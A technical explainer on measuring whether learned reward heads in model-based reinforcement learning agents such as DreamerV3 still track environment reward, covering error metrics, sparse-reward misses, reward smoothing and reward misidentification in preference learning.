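# Measuring whether a learned reward head still tracks environment reward

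## Reward heads and the states on which their errors are counted

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A good policy earns a high return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

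Some agents also contain a reward head, the part of the network that predicts reward. Because steps in the real environment take time and sometimes wear out hardware, these agents do much of their practice in a simulator called a world model, a network trained to predict what would happen next. The environment gives no reward there, so the policy learns from the rewards the head predicts.

How well such a policy does outside the simulator depends on how accurate the reward head is in the states the policy steers toward. Most tests report an average, which doesn't show whether the head is accurate in those states.

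### How a Dreamer-style agent uses its reward head

The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer family. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to a 2018 agent by Ha and Schmidhuber with three separately trained parts: an image encoder, a forecaster of the encoder's output, and a controller trained on the forecasts. Dreamer merged the encoder and the forecaster into one jointly trained model. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic cycle. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3, which the following steps describe.

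1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores sequences of observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer.
2. An encoder turns each stored observation into a compact code. Together with a recurrent memory of earlier steps, this code forms the latent state, the vector in which the network summarises what it has observed so far.
3. The latent dynamics update the memory from the previous latent state and action, and predict the next code from the memory alone. Because this prediction needs no new observation, the model can run on by itself.
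4. The reward head, a small network, reads the latent state and predicts the reward. Its training target is the reward the environment really paid at that step. Two other heads reconstruct the observation and predict whether the episode continues.
5. Starting from latent states of replayed data, the model generates imagined rollouts, sequences of states that never touch the environment. An actor network chooses the actions, the reward head prices each state, and a critic network learns to predict the return. The actor learns to choose actions that raise it.

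DreamerV3's imagined rollouts are 16 steps long, and the critic estimates the rewards after that. In *Koopman Dreamer*, a recent variant, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the training target as G = r̂ + γĉ[(1 − λ)V′ + λG′], where r̂ is the predicted reward, ĉ the predicted chance that the episode continues, V′ the critic's estimate for the next state, G′ the same target one step later, and λ a mixing weight. An error in r̂ therefore also enters the critic's estimates, which carry it to states many steps away.

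The regression in step 4 differs slightly from ordinary least squares. The head assigns probabilities to exponentially spaced bins and predicts the weighted average of their positions, which keeps very large rewards from producing very large gradients. Hafner and colleagues also set the head's output weights to zero at the start, because they noticed that with random weights the head and the critic could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning.

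How a reward head can go wrong depends on which losses update which weights. The reward loss updates the head and, in DreamerV3's normal mode, also updates the encoder through the latent state. Reconstruction and the losses that make codes predictable also update the encoder, but not the head, because none of them depends on its output. The actor's and critic's losses on imagined rollouts update neither. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for its own Dreamer agents, with one exception. In ordinary supervised training, a further value loss, computed on replayed data with weight 0.3, also shapes the latent state.

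The actor cannot alter the head, so it can raise its score only by steering towards states where the head's output is already high. In the 2019 agent, Hafner and colleagues pass the actor's gradient backwards through the predicted rewards and the dynamics, so the actor's updates directly follow the gradient of the head's output. DreamerV3 uses a different estimator, which makes an action more likely when its imagined return exceeds the critic's estimate.

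Keller and colleagues also use a detached head. While their agents explore using intrinsic rewards such as curiosity, a stop-gradient between the latent state and the head lets task rewards train the head without changing the encoder. For a new task, they reinitialize the head, train it for 5,000 updates with the world model frozen, and only then let reward gradients reach the encoder.

All these heads have their own reward loss, so it makes sense to ask whether they still track reward. The question makes much less sense for the networks introduced in *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016). Value iteration is a classical planning method that repeatedly sets the value of each state to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. The networks carry out these repetitions with convolution and max-pooling layers. In the paper's grid-world test, a first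 stage turns a picture of the map into a "reward" for each cell, the planning layers run on it, and the network outputs an action. Training compares only that action with the optimal one.

Nothing ever compares the output of the "reward" layer with environment reward. Tamar and colleagues say its values are "not necessarily the true rewards". High values at the goal and negative values near obstacles will produce the right route whatever rewards the environment gives, so a large gap between the layer's values and environment reward is not a fault.

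### Four ways to stop tracking reward

Losses other than the reward-prediction loss can change the reward head. Dreamer's design prevents this, but a head loses that protection if it shares layers with another output or receives gradients from a policy loss, as in a value iteration network. Training then settles on a compromise between predicting reward and reducing the other losses.

A reward head's predictions can change even when its weights don't, because the encoder may start to map the same observation to a different point in latent space. In Dreamer, this can happen because the losses of all components jointly shape the latent space, as *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes. When Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients on 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on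 the reconstruction gradients, so the representation the head uses mainly serves another purpose. The head keeps training and so adapts as the encoder changes, though presumably less closely for observations that are rare in replay. Detaching the head doesn't help, because the encoder still changes and the reward loss no longer trains it to keep the information the head needs.

The policy can move to new states even if the reward head's weights don't change. The head learned from states that earlier policies visited, and a policy that is better, or only looks better in imagined rollouts, visits different ones.

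Finally, the environment's reward can change while the head still fits the old one. Several papers test this with a reaching task that has two rewarded targets. The experimenters change one target's reward midway, then supply experience only from the zone around that target. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), neither DreamerV2 nor its predecessor PlaNet adapted. Stale rewards in the replay buffer left the head's predictions too high. Emptying the buffer when the reward changed did not make the agents adapt either, because the head then forgot the rewards outside the zone.

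*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports the same dilemma with buffer size. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 learned the new reward of about 1 at the changed target but completely forgot the other target. A buffer that discards old data only near new data solved both problems. Ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). How accurate such a reward head appears depends heavily on the data used to test it. A stale head appears accurate on a large buffer full of old rewards, and a head that has forgotten the old rewards appears accurate if it is tested only on recent experience.

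Semantic drift is a change in what the head's output depends on, so that it no longer represents environment reward even if it still fits old data. Suppose a maze gives reward at the exit, and a green lamp hangs above the exit in every maze the agent has seen. If the output comes to depend on the lamp, the head will show no error on the old data but will predict reward at a lamp in a dead end. Interfering losses and a moving encoder can cause this by changing the function from observation to prediction. When the policy changes, that function stays the same, but the new states reveal what it already depended on. When the environment's reward changes, the correct predictions change rather than the function.

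A noisy reward head still depends on the right feature, but it predicts slightly too high or too low because it had little training data or the reward itself was random. More data from the same states reduces these errors, but it won't stop a head from depending on a lamp if the mazes in that data all have a lamp at the exit.

### Five places to count error

A reward head's error is an average over states s drawn from a coverage distribution. For squared error, this average is E[(r̂(s) − r(s))²]. Five choices of coverage distribution are common.

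Training data are the easiest to obtain, but the head's error on them shows only whether the regression has worked. Held-out data come from the same source but are not used in training. Error on them can reveal memorisation, but not how the head performs on states that the source rarely or never contains. Off-policy data come from another policy, such as a random one, a human player or an earlier version of the agent. They can cover many more states, but they are not selected to include the ones that matter.

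One can also run the current policy in the real environment and compare predicted with actual reward at each step. This weights errors by how often the policy reaches each state (its visitation distribution) and detects overestimated rewards that the policy is pursuing. However, it requires steps in the real environment, it misses good states that the policy avoids because the head underrates them, and its results apply only to that policy. The last limit matters because a learned reward can look adequate with the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* shows for rewards learned from preferences.

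The remaining states are imagined ones, on which the head is used. Li and colleagues point out that the heads are trained on latent states that a real observation has just corrected, but in imagination they are applied to states that the dynamics model produces without new observations. A head can be accurate on the corrected states and inaccurate on the imagined ones. Errors on imagined states are hard to measure because these states have no recorded true reward. Obtaining one requires replaying the same actions in the real environment, and no environment produces some of the imagined states.

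### One false state in a thousand

Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, equally likely in the test data. In 100 states the reward is 1 per step, and in the other 900 it is 0. The head predicts the reward exactly in every state except one of the 900, where it predicts 2.

Its squared error there is 2² = 4, and the average over all states is 4/1,000 = 0.004. Always guessing the mean reward of 0.1 would give an average of 0.09, so the head explains over 95% of the variance, which is excellent by the usual standards.

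Suppose the agent can choose any state and stay there, with γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 on every step then gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The head predicts a return of 10 for each of the hundred rewarding states and 20 for the false state, so an agent that optimises the learned reward stays in the false state, where its true return is 0. It would have earned 10 in any of the rewarding states, so its regret is 10. Regret is the true return lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward instead of the one that is best for the real reward.

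The same head gets very different marks in the five places:

| Where the error is counted | States in the example | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A sample that happened to miss the false state | 0 |
| Held-out data | All 1,000 states equally | 0.004 |
| Another policy's data | An older policy that stays in a paying state | 0 |
| Current policy's states | The false state, again and again | 4 |
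| Imagined states | The false state, reached inside the model | 4, if someone can supply the true reward |

Zero error on the training data is plausible because a thousand random draws miss any given state with a probability of about 0.37. A test set of that size would miss it just as often, and the head would then appear perfect. In an environment with a million states, one of which has a false predicted reward, the average error falls to 0.000004 but the regret is still 10. No threshold on average error can rule out such regret unless one also knows how rare the worst states are. False rewards also accumulate more over longer horizons. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, a false reward of 2 at every step adds up to about 667.

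The damage came from the direction and location of the error. If the head predicts −2 in the worthless state instead of 2, the average error is again 0.004, but the optimiser avoids that state and the regret is 0. If the error is instead in a state whose true reward is 1, and the head predicts 3 there, the average error is still 0.004. The predicted total is then 30 and the agent earns 10, the same gap of 20 as in the original case, but the regret is 0 because no state has a higher reward. If an otherwise exact head adds 5 to every prediction, its mean squared error is 25 and its policy is still optimal. Potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference of state potentials to a reward, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and the reward distance EPIC is designed to ignore such differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* includes this principle in its definition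 of model error, which should be "judged by its effect on planning rather than by its statistical fit".

### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

Write J for the true return of a policy and Ĵ for the return the head predicts. The regret of the chosen policy then splits into three parts:

J(best) − J(chosen) = [J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(best) − Ĵ(chosen)] + [Ĵ(chosen) − J(chosen)]

The middle part can never be positive, because the optimiser chose the policy with the highest predicted return. Regret can therefore arise only if the head underrates the best policy or overrates the chosen one. In the example, the three parts are 0, −10 and 20. Underestimates cause regret less easily than overestimates do. An underestimate matters only if it falls on the best policy and no equally good policy is left, so in the example the head would have to underrate all hundred paying states. A single overestimate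 is enough on any state the policy can reach, and maximising predicted return amounts to searching for such a state.

The same selection effect occurs with random noise. Suppose every prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The optimiser picks the rewarding state with the largest error, and the largest of a hundred such errors averages about 0.25. The predicted return is then about 12.5, but the actual return is 10. Selection has biased the prediction for the chosen state upward, even though the errors are unbiased over all states. The agent loses no reward here because noise this small never ranks a zero-reward state above the rewarding ones, whereas the false state's error of 2 does rank it above them.

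After each batch of imagined rollouts, an actor shifts its action probabilities slightly towards actions that scored well, rather than comparing a thousand states at once. Once a few rollouts have reached a state whose reward the head overestimates, later rollouts reach it more often.

An agent that keeps collecting real data has some protection against overestimated rewards. It visits the overrated state, receives a reward of 0, and stores it, and later rounds of regression lower the prediction. Underestimates are corrected less because the policy avoids those states and collects little data from them. This protection requires new data from the overrated state, so it fails when the agent trains on a fixed dataset, or when the state occurs only in imagined rollouts and cannot be reached in the real environment.

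## How DreamerV3's reward head missed sparse rewards

The head in the last example predicted a reward that did not exist, but a head can also predict no reward where the environment gives one. This is harmless if a policy that doesn't rely on the missed reward is just as good. There is usually no such policy in a sparse-reward task, where most steps give no reward and a few give a lot.

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's reward head missed many rare rewards, and that the agent performed worse as a result. In a robot-arm task with three jobs in order, the head did not reliably predict the reward for finishing the second job, and the agent got stuck after the first. In a task where a wheel loader must tip rocks into a truck, the head missed the reward for dumping, and the agent often dropped the rocks beside the truck.

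### Why predicting zero costs so little

If the environment gives a reward of 1 on one step in 1,000 and 0 on all the others, a head that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001. A head that predicts the reward one step early is much more useful to a policy, but its error is 0.002 because it is wrong on two steps, the step where it predicts 1 and the next, where it predicts 0. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why reward heads miss sparse rewards.

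The argument is incomplete because a head can spread its prediction over several steps. If nine consecutive frames look alike and the reward is equally likely to fall on any of them, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 1/9 on each, which adds up to the right total. Its summed squared error is 0.89, compared with 1 for predicting zero. The useful prediction therefore has the lower error, but only by 11%, or about 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps. A network trained on few examples of the event could easily fail to learn from so small a difference. With absolute error, zero is the best prediction whenever more than two steps look alike. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that absolute error made the agent significantly worse on the robot-arm task.

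In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues use a third loss, which trains the head's bin probabilities on targets that divide the probability between the two bins nearest the true reward. The head's output weights start at zero, so it predicts 0 until training changes them. Sparse rewards remained hard to predict with all three losses.

In the 1,000-step example, explained variance would show that the head is useless. Always predicting the mean reward of 0.001 gives practically the same error, so the head explains none of the variance. Explained variance is less revealing on real tasks because they often mix rare bonuses with frequent small rewards. The robot-arm task typically gives between 0 and 10 per step and adds 300 for each finished job. In raw units, a missed bonus adds 90,000 to the squared error, which would be hard to overlook. But Lee and colleagues follow DreamerV3 in compressing the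 targets with sign(x)·ln(1 + |x|), which turns 300 into 5.7 and 10 into 2.4. Missing the bonus then adds only about six times as much squared error as missing an ordinary reward of 10, and an episode has 300 decisions but at most three bonuses. A head that predicts the ordinary rewards well can therefore miss every bonus and still have a low average error.

### Counting hits at the exact reward step

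Lee and colleagues used four tasks with sparse rewards. Two were the robot arm (RoboDesk) and the wheel loader (Earthmoving). In the third, Hand, a robot hand had to turn a block to a series of orientations. The fourth was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water or mining a diamond. RoboDesk, Earthmoving and Hand also give dense rewards for partial progress.

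It is hard for anyone to tell exactly when some of these rewards occur. The robot arm gets its bonus when the block first touches the bin, a moment the camera does not show clearly. Lee and colleagues conclude that ambiguity can't fully explain the misses, because the head also missed most rewards in Crafter, which they call deterministic and fully observable. But Crafter may not be fully observable, since collecting water earns a reward only if the agent hasn't done it before, and the current image may not show whether it has.

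They also tested two simpler explanations on the robot arm: that the head had seen too few sparse rewards, and that it was too small. When they drew a sequence containing a sparse reward half of the time, the agent improved, but it learned more slowly than with their own remedy. Enlarging the head from four layers of 768 units to six of 1,280 had a negligible effect.

DreamSmooth addressed the missed rewards by training DreamerV3's reward head on smoothed rewards. It then measured how often the original and smoothed heads predicted a reward in Crafter at the exact step where the environment gave one. A prediction counted as a hit if it exceeded half of the true reward for the original head, or half of the smoothed reward for the smoothed head. Crafter has 22 achievements, three of which neither agent reached. The smoothed head had the higher hit rate on 15 of the other 19.

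However, the two heads had to meet different thresholds. The Gaussian smoothing that Lee and colleagues used spreads a lone reward of 1 into a hump that peaks at about 0.13, so the new head needed to predict only about 0.07, while the old one needed to predict 0.5. The hump is also wide enough that a prediction three steps early or late still passes. The comparison therefore shows how well each head predicts its own target, and the new head's target is easier. It also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a head that predicted 1 on every step would score 100%.

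### What smoothing does to the head's meaning

When an episode ends, smoothing replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, with Σᵢ fᵢ = 1

The weights fᵢ can follow a bell curve (Gaussian smoothing), be equal over a window (uniform smoothing), or decay over past steps only (an exponential moving average). The agent stores the smoothed rewards and trains only on those.

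Uniform smoothing over nine steps turns a reward of 1 into nine rewards of 1/9. Predicting zero then gives a summed squared error of 0.111, while predicting the whole block one step early gives 0.025, less than a quarter as much. Before smoothing, predicting the reward one step early gave twice the error of predicting zero. The smoothed target is the same spread-out prediction that squared error weakly favoured for nine indistinguishable frames.

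A head trained on smoothed rewards also no longer predicts the environment's reward. Even if it fits the smoothed rewards perfectly, its squared error against the original rewards is again 0.89 per event, barely better than that of a head that always predicts zero. A test against the original rewards would therefore reject both heads, even though the smoothed one is useful. A fair test of fit uses the smoothed target, but whether that target still leads to the right policy must be checked separately.

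Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards preserves the optimal policies if the state includes the history and each moved reward is scaled by the right power of the discount. Under those conditions, the change is a case of potential shaping. (Their published code omits the discount, which matters little over a few steps.) The proof does not apply to Gaussian and uniform smoothing, which also use future rewards. With these methods, the correct prediction beside a tree depends on whether the agent goes on to collect wood from it, which changes with the policy. The reward head then has to predict some future reward, as the critic does, while the replay buffer still holds targets from policies that behaved differently.

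### Better hit rates and lower returns

Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved DreamerV3's returns on the robot arm, the hand and the wheel loader. Smoothing also helped two other model-based agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the hand task. It made little difference on seven control tasks and six Atari games where reward was already easy to predict. The main comparisons on the sparse tasks used three training runs each, but the agents differed only in their reward targets, which is good evidence that the missed rewards had been limiting DreamerV3's returns.

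In Crafter, the same two kinds of smoothing gave a lower return than ordinary DreamerV3, even though the hit rate rose. Lee and colleagues suspected that false positives were the cause and tested this with one-sided versions of uniform smoothing. The version that used only past rewards did best, followed by the symmetric version and then the one that used only future rewards. In plots of five evaluation episodes, heads trained to predict rewards before they arrived often predicted substantial reward where the environment gave none, while the ordinary head made few such errors but missed many real rewards.

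An actor trained on such predictions can get imagined reward by preparing for an achievement without ever completing it. The hit rate cannot show this because it is calculated only from steps where the environment gives a reward.

The false-positive rate is the share of unrewarded steps on which the head predicts a reward. When rewards are rare, even a low rate can make most predicted rewards false. Suppose rewards occur once in 1,000 steps, and a head detects 90% of them but also predicts a reward on 1% of unrewarded steps. It makes about 10 false predictions for every 0.9 correct ones, so its precision (the share of predicted rewards that are real) is only 8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47%. *OS-Themis* (2026) makes the general argument for agents that operate graphical interfaces, whose reward signal judges whole attempts. Once recall (the share of real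 successes that the signal detects) is high enough, it makes sense to accept slightly lower recall for a larger cut in false positives, especially while successes are rare. But if recall falls too far, good behaviour is rarely rewarded and learning slows. In Crafter, the head seems to have predicted too many false rewards with smoothing and missed too many real ones without it.

### What later agents changed

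*SLOPE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested Gaussian smoothing on robot tasks in the Meta-World benchmark whose only reward is 1 for success. Adding it to MoDem, an agent that starts from a few demonstrations and plans with a learned reward head, gave no significant gain. Smoothing moves a reward only a short way back in time, and a failed attempt contains no reward to move. The tasks where smoothing had worked best also had dense rewards that could lead the agent towards the sparse one.

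This is one reimplementation, on a different agent and with one kernel width, in a paper that proposes a rival method. The paper's more general point does not depend on the experiment. Even a perfect head predicts zero almost everywhere in a sparse-reward task, so the planner cannot distinguish among plans that fall short of the goal. A head with perfect recall and no false positives tracks reward, but the agent may still learn nothing from it.

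SLOPE's method trains the head on reward plus a potential-shaping term taken from the agent's value estimates, so comparing its output with raw reward would show large errors by design, as with smoothing. In their DreamerV3 version, Li and colleagues leave the head's target alone and add the shaping term later, when they compute the critic's targets. This seems better for testing the head, because its output should still equal environment reward.

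*Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the true reward as the target but changes how the head learns it. The head classifies rewards into 128 bins, as DreamerV3's does, but the training target spreads probability over neighbouring bins, which blurs a reward's size but not its timing. The agent also draws 30% of its world-model training examples with a preference for those with high loss. Missed rewards add to that loss, so this could replay rare events more often without anyone specifying them in advance, although errors in predicted observations add to it too.

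In tests on eight Atari games and eight control tasks, removing either change lowered scores. The scores don't measure whether the head detected more rewards, and the gain may have come from the critic, which also uses the bins. Simulus also predicts too low a value when a large reward is uncertain, because it averages over bins on the compressed scale and then undoes the compression. If the head assigns a 20% chance to a reward of 300 and an 80% chance to zero, the prediction is about 2, although the mean is 60. For a reward of 1 with the same probabilities, the prediction is 0.15 instead of 0.2.

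### Measuring recall, false positives and error by reward size

The table scores four heads on 1,000 steps with a single reward of 1. A prediction above 0.5 counts as a predicted reward.

| Head | Mean squared error | Squared error at the reward step | Recall at the exact step | Recall within one step | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 | 0.0010 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
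| Predicts 1 one step early | 0.0020 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Predicts 1/9 on nine steps | 0.0009 | 0.79 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact, plus ten false rewards of 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

The first and third heads have nearly the same mean squared error and the same recall at this threshold. If the threshold is lowered to half of 1/9, however, the third head reaches 100% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Any report of recall should therefore state the threshold and the timing tolerance. The recall of two heads is comparable only if they use the same threshold, or thresholds that give equal false-positive rates.

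Allowing some timing error also helps find the cause of a miss. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, trained a detector to read rewards from Atari frames and applied it to imagined rollouts. With their deterministic world models, a tolerance of eight steps recovered few of the missed rewards, so most of the events were missing from the imagined frames. Smoothing the head's target would not restore events the world model never generates. A diffusion model, which samples a possible next frame instead of predicting an average one, raised recall in Freeway from 0.09 to 0.94 and cut the error in return from 0.60 to 0.15. In Breakout, recall rose only from 0.07 to 0.23.

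Liu and Tang also measured how much these few steps matter. They took 60-step imagined rollouts from three published Atari agents (DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus) and three models of their own, and replaced some imagined frames with real ones from a rollout with the same actions. Replacing the frames around rewards and episode endings removed a median of 70% of the error in return, compared with 17% for frames at an equal number of random steps. Replacing the frames with the largest pixel errors removed at most 15%. The pattern also held when the models' own reward heads predicted reward from the frames, in all 25 cases where the head was reliable on real frames. Boxing was an exception. DIAMOND's imagined return there was 6.67, while the true return was 2.31. Replacing the frames around rewards and episode endings removed only 12% of that error and replacing all the others removed 72%, so measuring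 recall at real rewards would have missed most of the problem.

Splitting the error by reward size keeps errors on rare bonuses from being hidden in the overall average. For the robot arm, this means separate averages for unrewarded steps, dense rewards up to about 10, and the bonuses of 300, all in raw units. Splitting by kind of event can be just as informative. In a maze task, *Perception into Imagination* (2026) separates arrivals at goals the agent can see from arrivals at goals it must remember. Giving reward prediction access to stored memory raised the predicted reward from 0.48 to 0.68 at visible goals and from 0.15 to 0.59 at remembered ones. A single average over all arrivals would have hidden how poorly the original head did on remembered goals.

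Like average error, these rates depend on whether the test episodes contain the states the policy now reaches. Recall is undefined for a reward that never occurs in those episodes. Lee and colleagues' count of 19 achievements leaves out the three that neither agent reached, which are probably among the hardest in the game.

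## A learned reward that passed its held-out test and misled the policy

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what can happen when a policy optimising a learned reward reaches states on which the reward was not tested. They trained rewards that ranked more than 92% of held-out pairs of trajectories correctly, yet policies that optimised those rewards did far worse than policies trained on the true reward. They call this combination of low test error and poor true performance reward misidentification.

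Their causal graph shows how this can happen. Causal features, such as the distance from a spoon to a mouth, determine the true reward. Nuisance features, such as a robot's joint angles, don't affect the reward but may vary with the causal ones. The learner has only the observed features, which may leave out some causal ones, and a label for each pair of trajectories. The label depends on the true reward and any annotator mistakes. The learner can often fit the labels using a nuisance feature, as the head in the maze example did with the lamp, and testing on the held-out pairs won't reveal this.

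### Tasks and preferences

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. The true reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large torques. In Feeding, a robot must bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm without pressing too hard.

Each task has a programmed reward, which took the place of a human annotator. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on it and then made the expert act at random on 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of steps. This gave 40, 120 or 324 trajectories, and they labelled every possible pair by its true returns, for 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. A small network then learned a reward r̂ by maximising the likelihood of the labels under the Bradley–Terry model:

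P(B preferred to A) = exp(r̂(B)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))]

Here r̂(A) is the sum of predicted rewards along trajectory A. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. If each of the six noise levels accounted for ten of the 60 trajectories, 85% of the pairs compared trajectories with different amounts of noise. A reward that only roughly separates competent from clumsy behaviour would rank most of those pairs correctly.

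### High accuracy and the wrong policy

The table gives the results with the largest dataset, averaged over three runs. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for a reference policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
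| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the worse policy had the higher learned return. Poor policy training alone can't explain this, because the reference policy would have had the higher learned return if the learned reward had been sound.

Policy training does seem to have been the problem in HalfCheetah, a running task. The reward learned from 52,326 comparisons gave the reference policy a return of 816 and the policy trained on that learned reward a return of 191. This ranking was correct, but the optimiser had failed to find the better policy. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends mostly on forward speed, an input the network received directly. Even in HalfCheetah, the reward learned from 780 comparisons ranked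 the worse policy higher, despite a validation accuracy of 97.1%.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the learned reward rose slightly with angular velocity. Spinning pushed the velocity so far beyond its usual range that even this small slope produced a large learned reward.

In most of the Feeding training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. If x is the spoon's position in metres relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face, the distance penalty −|x| equals x whenever the spoon is in front. A network that learns x fits those states perfectly, but 30 cm behind the mouth it predicts +0.3 instead of −0.3, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

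### More data, fewer features and larger networks

More comparisons raised the success rate in Feeding from 6% with the smallest dataset to 60% with the largest. In Reacher, the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The success rate in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. The larger datasets contained the same kinds of trajectories and so, presumably, the same correlations.

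Removing nuisance features greatly improved performance on Reacher, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left more of them in. Removing them didn't help on Feeding, because the feature that caused the problem there, signed distance, is itself causal.

Larger reward networks steadily improved performance on Feeding with the largest dataset, but in Reacher the gain disappeared as the network grew further. With small datasets, larger networks did worse. Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to which reward to use. When the simulated annotators made mistakes, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

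Hiding causal features from the reward network hurt the policy more. In a Feeding experiment where the network received all the causal features, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, presumably because this network was larger than the one in the table. When the network could not observe the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot spilled the spoon's contents before bringing it to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations still succeeded 99% of the time, so those observations were enough to do the task but not to learn the reward.

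### Comparing training states with visited states

Tien and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from the reward's training data by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the training data. They used its output to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions and added the two estimates. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. In Feeding, the sum was 4.7 when the reward network received all the causal features as input and 45.7 when it didn't.

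However, the divergence doesn't measure reward error, because a policy that improves on the training trajectories also moves away from them. Removing nuisance features cut the divergence from 18.7 to 8.6 in Itch Scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 in Feeding.

Tien and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards using the EPIC distance, where lower means closer. On the training distribution, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233), but on the states visited during policy training it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). In Feeding, a reward learned from labels with under 3% mistakes was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels on the training distribution (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on visited states (0.164 against 0.130). In both cases, choosing the reward that was closer on the training distribution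 would have meant choosing the worse one on visited states. The problem with the hidden food was easier to detect, because that reward was far from the true reward on both sets of states (0.684 and 0.699).

### What applies to a reward head

A comparison gives at most one bit about two whole trajectories and doesn't show which steps were good. A reward head is trained on a number at every step, so it has much more information, and no annotator can mislabel its data. It also predicts in the environment's units, so subtracting the true return from its predicted return gives the return gap. Subtracting the true returns in the table from the learned ones would be meaningless, because comparisons between trajectories of equal length don't fix the reward's zero point.

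The spoon example applies in full, since a head trained to predict −|x| can't distinguish −|x| from x if all its data come from the front. The problem of missing information also applies, because regression can't teach a head to predict reward for food that its latent state leaves out. Tien and colleagues also fixed the dataset before training the policy, so their setup is closer to an agent that learns offline than to a Dreamer agent that keeps collecting experience.

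*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing a reward head. In one variant, the reward network was trained to predict the true total reward of short clips instead of learning from comparisons. This worked much worse than comparisons on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. But the variant received new labels throughout training, so it doesn't show how well regression on a fixed dataset would work.

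### Newer evidence for and against

The 2022 experiments used small networks and short lists of features, but later work with camera images found a similar weakness. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards for picking up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. Accuracy was 98% on held-out pairs and 54% after they swapped the colours. With images as input, it fell from 83% to 17%, so the reward usually ranked the wrong cube higher. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task improved ordinary preference learning only marginally. The experimenters chose the altered states themselves, so the swap doesn't show that training a policy on the reward would lead it to such states.

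Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that many reward errors do little or no harm. They prove that if the learned reward is wrong only on outputs that the initial policy rarely produces, the trained policy stays close to the one the true reward would have given. This is consistent with the example of the false state in a thousand, because the guarantee holds only for a limited training time T, and the total probability it allows for those outputs shrinks in proportion to exp(−10B²T), where B is the length of the longest feature vector. With B = 1, T = 1 and a reward error of 2, it keeps the two policies within a distance of 0.1 only if those outputs have a total probability below about five in a million. The bound may be far from tight, and the proof covers only simple policies that make a single choice.

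Shang and colleagues also show that an error can help, since underrating a mediocre output that the policy often produces can stop training from getting stuck on it. Adjusting ranking accuracy for how harmful each mistake would be usually made it a better predictor of how trained language models performed, although the correlation could still be weak. The damage an error does therefore depends on the starting policy and the amount of optimisation, as well as on what the final policy visits.

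### Reweighting held-out errors

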